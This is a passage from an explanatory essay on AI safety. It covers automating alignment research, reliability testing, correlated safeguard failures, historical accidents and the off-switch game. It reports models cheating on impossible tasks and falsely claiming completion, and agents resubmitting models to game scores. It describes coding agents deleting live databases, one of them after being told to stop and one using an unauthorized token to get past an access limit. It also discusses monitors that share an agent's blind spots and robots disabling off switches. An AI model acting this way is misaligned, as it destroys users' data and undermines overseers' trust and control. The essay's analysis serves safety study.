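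Honest errors should be easier to find than sabotage. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose checks catch an employee's innocent bugs but would miss bugs the employee had deliberately hidden. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this advantage will last. When developers train a model on human approval, they correct only the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are hard to see even though nobody has hidden them.

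This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is still limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they concern cheating and lying that the developers caught. Honest errors that nobody has noticed are hard to count.

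### Ten studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

Suppose the overseers begin with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

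Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the overseers should still give a 10% chance that the shared theory is false. If it is, the papers reveal nothing and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

The overseers would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about 50 if they treated the papers as independent. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is false. Checking each paper separately wouldn't reveal the problem either.

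AI research could make such links more common, since copies of one model tend to share errors. The overseers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, to make it easier to see how they depend on one another. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the overseers would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

### Ten faults and a score for each

In 2026, two teams gave research tasks to agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did very well on one team's tasks, which had a measurable score, but failed on the other team's open-ended questions.

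*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiment in which agents were given scores. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and try again.

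For each benchmark, the team measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The team then combined these shares using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a score of zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest measurements. The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

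For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to larger models and mostly held up in conversations where another AI system tried to draw out the fault.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck will have inflated it, as in the optimizer's curse.

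When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise. Such an agent could sincerely report a large safety improvement when it had improved little except its benchmark score. The unseen benchmark exposed the problem here, but researchers can write benchmarks only for dangers they have thought of. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a limit of their method.

The experiment included several checks on the agents. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results, and it couldn't edit the description afterwards. Monitors checked the method's code and looked for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods that the team reported as its best came from cheating. However, the monitors that approved the code ran on Opus 4.8, like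 the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

People could not have checked all this work in detail. A person who spent one working day on each method would need more than six years to check 1,601 of them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model help align a stronger one, as the path to disaster would require. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score, which Sonnet 5 had been working to raise, covered only the same ten faults, so other faults could have become worse without affecting it.

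### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

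They rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering successfully, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

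The agents seem to have made honest mistakes. They reported what they had done but misjudged what it showed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the records, and the agents abandoned attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

Another AI system reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. The reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important.

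The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the team repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

The experts easily spotted these errors, so the study doesn't show that flawed AI research fools people. But they had already spent months on the same questions, and the agents' papers were badly written. A company that asks agents to investigate something new won't have a reviewer who already knows the answer. If models improve at writing before they improve at judging evidence, their mistakes will also become more persuasive.

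### What a proof can settle

Mathematics allows a much stronger check, because a computer can verify a formal proof step by step. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Many include formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

A verified proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. People still have to decide whether the assumptions fit the world. Suppose an agent proves that a system will never deceive its operators, but defines deception as stating something the system believes is false. Even if the proof is valid, the system could still mislead its operators by leaving out an important fact.

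### Less time to find mistakes

AI systems already do enough research to affect how quickly more powerful models arrive. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express reports that, by METR's estimate, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80%. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

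Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Measured progress in the company's models sped up far less, so these self-reports are a poor guide to the overall pace of research. People also remain in charge of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

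Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress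 at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause.

METR measured progress in what models can do, not in making them safe. If capabilities started advancing twice as fast, a thorough six-month safety study would finish after what used to be a year's worth of progress, and the company might already be using a newer model to build the next one. 80,000 Hours warns that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

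AI can also speed up safety research, but perhaps less than it speeds up capabilities research. Chen's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study it. Chen and colleagues expect alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

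### The case for using AI anyway

Carlsmith thinks people should try very hard to automate safety research despite these dangers. If AI greatly speeds up capabilities work while safety depends on a few slow human researchers, he expects those researchers won't have enough time. Refusing the agents' help would avoid their mistakes but could leave important safety problems unsolved.

Human researchers also make mistakes and approve each other's. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same subset of papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. AI research can be an improvement without being free of error, but only if its errors aren't concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

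Carlsmith is most optimistic about safety research that relies on experiments. Researchers can copy an AI model, change one thing about it, examine its internal workings and run it again within minutes, which no biologist can do with an animal. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging AI work in other fields, and some of those methods should carry over to safety.

He hopes automated experiments will also help with conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields could then try to reach those results with the model's help. If a way of questioning the model or having it debate a copy of itself led the physicists to the right answers, researchers would have some reason to trust that method on questions nobody has answered.

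Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments of this broad kind could get most of the way to AI systems that match the best human safety researchers. But he accepts that someone would still have to combine the results to judge whether those systems are safe to use, which is partly conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that better oversight methods will be ready for that judgment. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier parts for people to check, but some parts may still be hard to judge. Existing methods also don't solve the problem of the ten papers that share an assumption, because they have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Agents might help by replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of its findings. People could check these studies more thoroughly, and the studies would have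 fewer hidden links between them.

The AI reviews in Kirgis's study suggest that models can recognise some bad research even when they can't produce good research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fair test would also need to include good papers.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses agents to help find them. This would show which kinds of error get past review and which review methods catch the most. The hidden errors might differ from the ones that agents make sincerely, so researchers would also need to collect real mistakes, such as the ones Nguyen found, and test whether reviewers can spot them without knowing the answers.

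## Whether ordinary safety engineering can contain AI mistakes

Engineers keep dangerous machinery fairly safe even though its operators make mistakes. They test equipment before using it, build in safety margins, add automatic shutoffs and investigate accidents. If these practices contain AI mistakes as well as they contain human ones, an honest error by an AI system at a dam should usually cause only repairable damage, and safety researchers can concentrate on systems with bad motives.

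Google DeepMind takes roughly the view that ordinary safety engineering can contain AI mistakes. Its 2025 paper on AI safety discusses mistakes briefly, then leaves them out to concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

### The argument for setting mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which they define as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Their main reason is that a mistake has no adversary behind it. An AI system with a hidden aim might look for a way around its safeguards, but a system that is merely wrong about a valve has no reason to search for a pressure at which the safety cut-out fails.

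Defences against adversaries should also stop mistakes. A power company that has protected its grid against saboteurs has already blocked many of the commands that a confused operator might send. Where there are no adversaries, as in much of industrial safety, ordinary precautions have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues concede that this is partly because the threshold for severe harm is so high. Even the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, might not meet it.

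Safety researchers suggest four precautions. The first is to make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of skill or information. The second is to keep AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes. Developers can also use a *shield*, a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect, as DeepMind did with an AI system that cools data centres. Finally, they can deploy a system in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do, and fix the problems they find before moving to more dangerous settings.

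Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to do more harm as AI systems act more in the world. An agent working on one small part of a project may not know what the project is for. An agent that combines the parts may not know their weaknesses, much as NASA's senior managers failed to take engineers' concerns seriously enough before the *Challenger* disaster. Shah and colleagues also say a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm in military operations or in research that leads to a dangerous new technology.

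Their definition makes mistakes look safer in one respect, because it covers only a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm and leaves slower harms to the category of structural risks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes one such slower harm, drawing on a study of predictive policing. A program sends more officers to one district, the officers record more crime there, and the program uses those records to send still more officers. Each decision looks reasonable, so an engineer who checks decisions one at a time may find nothing to fix.

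### What a clean test record can show

Testing is very good at finding common errors. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, 1,000 trials will reveal about ten failures. Rare errors are much harder to rule out.

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so

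95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

This is why ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, as in the reservoir example. If a company's system passes that test and then performs 100 million tasks a year, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 100 failures a year. The true rate may be much lower, but the company can't tell from the trials whether to expect 100 failures or none.

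Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate what an engineer should expect after a clean record. If she begins with no opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, an evaluator should expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next 1,000. If she applies the same calculation to tasks, three million trials without a failure give only about a 3% chance of completing the next 100 million without one.

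An engineer may have reasons besides testing to be confident in a program, such as a simple design or long experience with similar programs, but then most of her confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a program runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failing. The engineer can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours only if she more or less believed that before the test.

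Regulators ask for even more in aviation, where critical systems on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure.

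Developers can test AI models more easily than aircraft because copies are cheap. Three million one-hour trials would cost $12 million at $4 an hour, which is what Anthropic's research agents cost. Checking the results is harder. If a person spent ten minutes on each trial, it would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

People also miss errors. In Anthropic's approval study, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands. If checkers notice a share *c* of failures, then *n* trials with no recorded failures give an upper bound of about 3/(*cn*) on the failure rate. If checkers notice only 10% of failures, three million such trials would rule out only rates above 1 in 100,000. The system could then fail 1,000 times a year.

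In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. A model might give a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts, so a tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. Instead, they estimate the chance of a bad answer for each question in a sample. The highest of these chances rises predictably as the sample grows, which lets them extrapolate to much larger numbers of questions. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

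A forecast based on 100,000 questions could cover 100 million, but the tester has to specify the bad behaviour in advance and recognise it when it occurs. That is feasible for instructions on making a poison, but much harder for a plausible but false report that a dam is sound, because the tester has to know the state of the dam.

### Fixing the faults that tests find

Developers can fix the faults that tests reveal, but each further improvement usually takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system, measuring time in units of running time:

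| Failures found so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the time between failures rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up before those that rarely cause them. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

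A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the repaired program is at least as reliable as before. This matters more for language models, because retraining a model to correct one answer can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. Strictly, the developer should then repeat the three million trials.

A company might instead point out that its previous models were all safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. An engineer with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe would still be 1 in 12, even if it resembles the first ten as closely as they resemble each other. A much more capable model, or one with new tools, may not resemble them that closely.

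### A new setting

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are representative of the work the system will do later. Suppose an AI system runs a dam in a mild valley, where 1 decision in 10,000 involves an ice storm. The system handles ordinary weather perfectly but makes a disastrous choice in 1 of every 500 storm decisions. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 5 million, so it has about a 55% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure.

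The company then installs the system in the mountains, where 1 decision in 10 involves an ice storm. The failure rate rises to 1 in 5,000, 200 times the limit the test seemed to establish. The software has not changed, and the original test was valid for the valley.

Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Engineers can do this with a bridge by testing it under a heavier load than it will ever carry, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software often has no equivalent of load. It may fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs, and engineers don't know which combinations to treat as severe.

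AI systems often move into new settings, because people give them new tools and try them on new jobs. Test designers may also misunderstand the setting, as Anthropic did when it ran misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Deploying a system in stages helps if each stage contains milder versions of the problems in the next. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so developers can notice flawed assumptions along the way. They also think AI could greatly speed up its own development, which would leave less time at each stage.

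A system can also move beyond what its developers tested by searching for better plans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a reassuring result for one case. If the score a system uses to compare plans is never wrong by more than ε, the plan it chooses can be at most 2ε worse than the best plan available. In the worst case, the best plan scores ε too low and the chosen plan scores ε too high.

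This guarantee covers every plan the system might choose, but developers can measure the error only on plans they have tried. A score that is accurate for 1,000 familiar ways of running a dam may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar one, and the optimizer's curse could then lead the system to choose it.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers usually combine several imperfect safeguards. If a monitor, a shield and a human reviewer each miss 1 dangerous error in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 error in a billion will get past all three. But if all three rely on the same false information in 1 case in 10,000, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, and adding more safeguards that use this information won't reduce it.

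Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to discover that programs' failures are linked. They imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate might instead be once in 10 million hours, and engineers could still test the programs for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. If they assumed independence, they would overestimate the safety of the combination by a factor of 1,000.

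Experiments have found connections between failures in less reliable software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Even programmers who work separately can make similar errors, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. This may also be why different language models often give the same wrong answer.

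A shield is safer if it enforces a fixed limit than if it relies on another language model's judgment.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He thought such accidents were likely in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

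Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the controls stopped sending power to hold the valve open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They came to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

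Nobody at the plant wanted to damage the reactor, and the operators acted sensibly given what they believed. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely, because they add parts that can interact or mislead operators. But the accident also supports DeepMind's case, because the thick building around the reactor kept in nearly all of the radioactive material without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong.

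Other researchers have found that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Complexity and tight coupling, the two properties in Perrow's theory, are also hard to measure, so the theory is hard to test. It is more useful for identifying where mistakes may spread than for predicting that they will.

The American long-distance telephone network shows how quickly that can happen. Littlewood and Strigini report that its switches met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault and sent its neighbours a message that it was back in service. Because of a bug in software that all 114 switches shared, messages arriving close together made the neighbours reset too. When they recovered, they sent out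 the same messages, and many calls failed for nine hours.

Großmann argues that very rare AI errors could become dangerous. A system makes more errors if people use it millions of times, and an error can spread if systems copy themselves or pass on their work. Competition may also favour systems that get results at the expense of safety. Only some of these factors can produce a catastrophe. If 100 separate failures a year each cost $10,000, the total is $1 million, which an insurer can cover. The same failure rate is much more dangerous if one failure can set off the other 99.

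### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards reported four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

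Petrov told his superiors the warning was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar never showed any missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of rocket engines. The error required a rare alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellites, which ordinary tests could easily have missed.

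Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so his decision was not the only thing preventing a war. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. Still, if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

Some invented figures show why a second system matters. Suppose the satellites raise a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. About 99 in 100 alarms will be false. If radar always detects a real attack and confirms only 1 false alarm in 1,000, about 9 in 10 confirmed alarms will be real.

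An AI system that combined the satellite and radar data into one assessment could remove the protection of checking one against the other. If the same mistake made it misread both, an alarm confirmed by radar would deserve no more trust than one from the satellites alone. If the system had a long record of being right, the officer on duty might also be less sceptical than Petrov, as the Patriot operators were.

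### Agents that deleted live data

Software companies now let AI agents change systems that their customers depend on. Several users have published accounts of agents that destroyed data, apparently because the agents believed something false.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business network SaaStr, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

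The same month, Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed and the agent didn't detect the failure. Each file it then moved overwrote the previous one, so only the last was left.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free course platform DataTalks.Club, described a larger loss in early 2026. He had asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used an old file that listed his live systems and ran a command that deleted everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, recovered it about a day later.

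In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, wrote that Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, wrongly guessing that this would affect only the test environment. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

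These accounts come from understandably upset customers, and the agents' explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence of what they believed. Nobody knows how many similar sessions ended safely, so the incidents don't give a failure rate. But they do show how a small misunderstanding can cause serious damage, because the agents had permission to delete important data, acted faster than anyone could check, and had access to some of the backups.

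Ordinary safety engineering addresses all of these problems. A company can keep test and live systems apart, give an agent only the access it needs, and store backups where the agent can't delete them. After Lemkin complained, Replit announced that it would automatically separate test and live databases. These incidents support DeepMind's view that known practices would prevent many AI mistakes, but they also show that companies don't always adopt those practices before something goes wrong.

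The PocketOS case casts more doubt on the claim that a mistaken system won't work against its safeguards. The agent does not seem to have wanted to destroy anything, but when it lacked access, it found a token that nobody had given it for that job. An agent determined to finish a task may treat a safeguard as another technical problem to solve. DeepMind's defences against misalignment would help here because they treat an AI system as an untrusted insider and limit what it can reach, so they should apply to well-meaning agents too.

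### From a costly mistake to a catastrophe

Losing a database can ruin a company, but harming humanity would take much more. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who makes a claim about catastrophe has to explain separately how the failure begins, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why people can't recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. They don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

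The evidence differs considerably between three possible routes:

| Route | What would make a mistake catastrophic | Closest real event |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | Leaders act on a false alarm before they can check it | The 1983 alarm |
| Infrastructure | Damage spreads widely and prevents its own repair | Large blackouts and software outages |
| Biology | Something harmful reproduces after its release | Accidents with viruses |

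False alarms of nuclear attack have happened, and a nuclear war would be impossible to undo. The checks between a false alarm and a war have worked every time so far, so there is no example of them failing. Sienicki and Sienicki point to research by SIPRI, a Swedish peace institute, on how AI could leave leaders less time to verify a warning. Safety also conflicts with defence, because a system that demands more proof before raising an alarm may miss a real attack. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civilian ones for this kind of reason.

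The leaders of the United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such control would stop an AI system from launching missiles by itself, but the system could still give a president a false warning.

There is strong evidence that one infrastructure fault can affect millions of people. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working without warning. The operators believed their part of the grid was normal while its power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some areas had no power for four days.

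In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff at airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike had not released this type of update in stages, and after the crash it promised to do so.

Both events were costly, and people recovered from both. A catastrophe would probably require physical damage across many regions at once, such as the loss of large transformers that take a year or more to replace. It would be worse if repair crews depended on the communications or AI systems that had failed. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even a very long outage doesn't prove recovery is impossible. The evidence is therefore much stronger for wide disruption than for permanent collapse.

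A biological mistake can keep growing after everyone has noticed it, as happened with the rabbits Thomas Austin released in Australia. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Estimates of the death toll run as high as about 700,000. If they are right about the origin, ordinary precautions failed to prevent a human mistake of that size.

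For AI, Shah and colleagues give the example of *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Without that warning, an AI system doing research might have developed mirror life unaware of the danger.

Großmann describes a more ordinary case, in which an AI system helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a new disease appears that relies on a very similar interaction. The same knowledge could then help someone make the disease worse. The system could not have foreseen this from the information available at the time.

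Both examples are hypothetical, and someone would still have to make and release the dangerous material. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss biology only in terms of deliberate misuse, although they devote a section to accidental catastrophe. The case for worrying about an honest AI error in biology therefore rests mainly on how irreversible the harm would be, as there is little evidence that AI has made such an error more likely.

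Flawed safety research could also cause a catastrophe by leading a company to trust a dangerous successor system. As in biology, it is hard to keep AI systems away from extreme stakes in this work because people may not know in advance which tasks are dangerous. Everyone knows that launching nuclear weapons is dangerous, so governments can ban AI from doing it. But a laboratory can't list an experiment as dangerous if neither its scientists nor its AI system yet know what it will produce.

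## Making a system hold back when it may be wrong

An AI system with a risky plan for a reservoir can carry it out, drop it, or ask an engineer first. Asking is a form of *deference*, which means letting an overseer decide instead of acting on one's own judgment. Several designs aim to make a system defer or act cautiously when it could be wrong. Most of them depend on the system doubting itself, so they offer little protection when it is confidently mistaken. Other limits work whatever the system believes, but they also block good actions.

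### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Let *u* be the plan's value to the human, who knows what *u* is. The robot is uncertain about *u*, so it values acting at E[*u*], the average of *u* weighted by the robot's probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the plan if *u* is above 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, and strictly better than both if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

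Say the robot gives a 90% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Then

acting = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

waiting = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The difference of 5 is the loss of 50 that the human can prevent, multiplied by its probability. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.94 and waiting 9.99. Waiting gains only 0.05, so if interrupting the human lowers the value of waiting by 0.1, the robot will act without asking.

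The robot uses its own beliefs to work out what asking is worth. If it is 99.9% sure when the evidence justifies only 90%, asking is really worth 5, but the robot won't give up even 0.1 to ask. The reservoir system from earlier makes the same mistake. It puts the loss from a burst at 1,000 and the chance of one at 0.01%, so it expects a question to save at most 0.1. At the true risk of 1%, the answer could save 10. If the farmers would lose 0.2 by waiting for an engineer, the system would fill the reservoir without asking.

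Asking also helps only if the overseer knows something the system doesn't. An engineer who relied on the same old survey would approve the plan. The robot in the game is unsure what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's wishes perfectly could still lack some fact about the world and choose a disastrous plan. The same calculation applies in both cases.

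### Overseers who make mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the case for deference weakens when the human makes mistakes. In their model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. A simpler version, in which the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *q* whatever the stakes, shows how the robot's confidence matters:

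| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 − 14*q* | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4*q* | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 − 10.04*q* | 0.5% |

A robot that is 99.9% sure it is right will ignore anyone who is wrong more than about once in 200 decisions, so it will ignore most competent adults just as it would a toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original results to any belief the robot could hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

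Human overseers tend to approve too much. In Anthropic's study of a coding agent, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An overseer who approved every good plan and stopped 13.6% of bad ones would raise the value of the first plan from 4 to about 4.7, whereas a perfect overseer would raise it to 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot doubt itself more strengthens its incentive to leave its off switch working, but that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excessive doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

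In the game, the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### When the system's model of people is wrong

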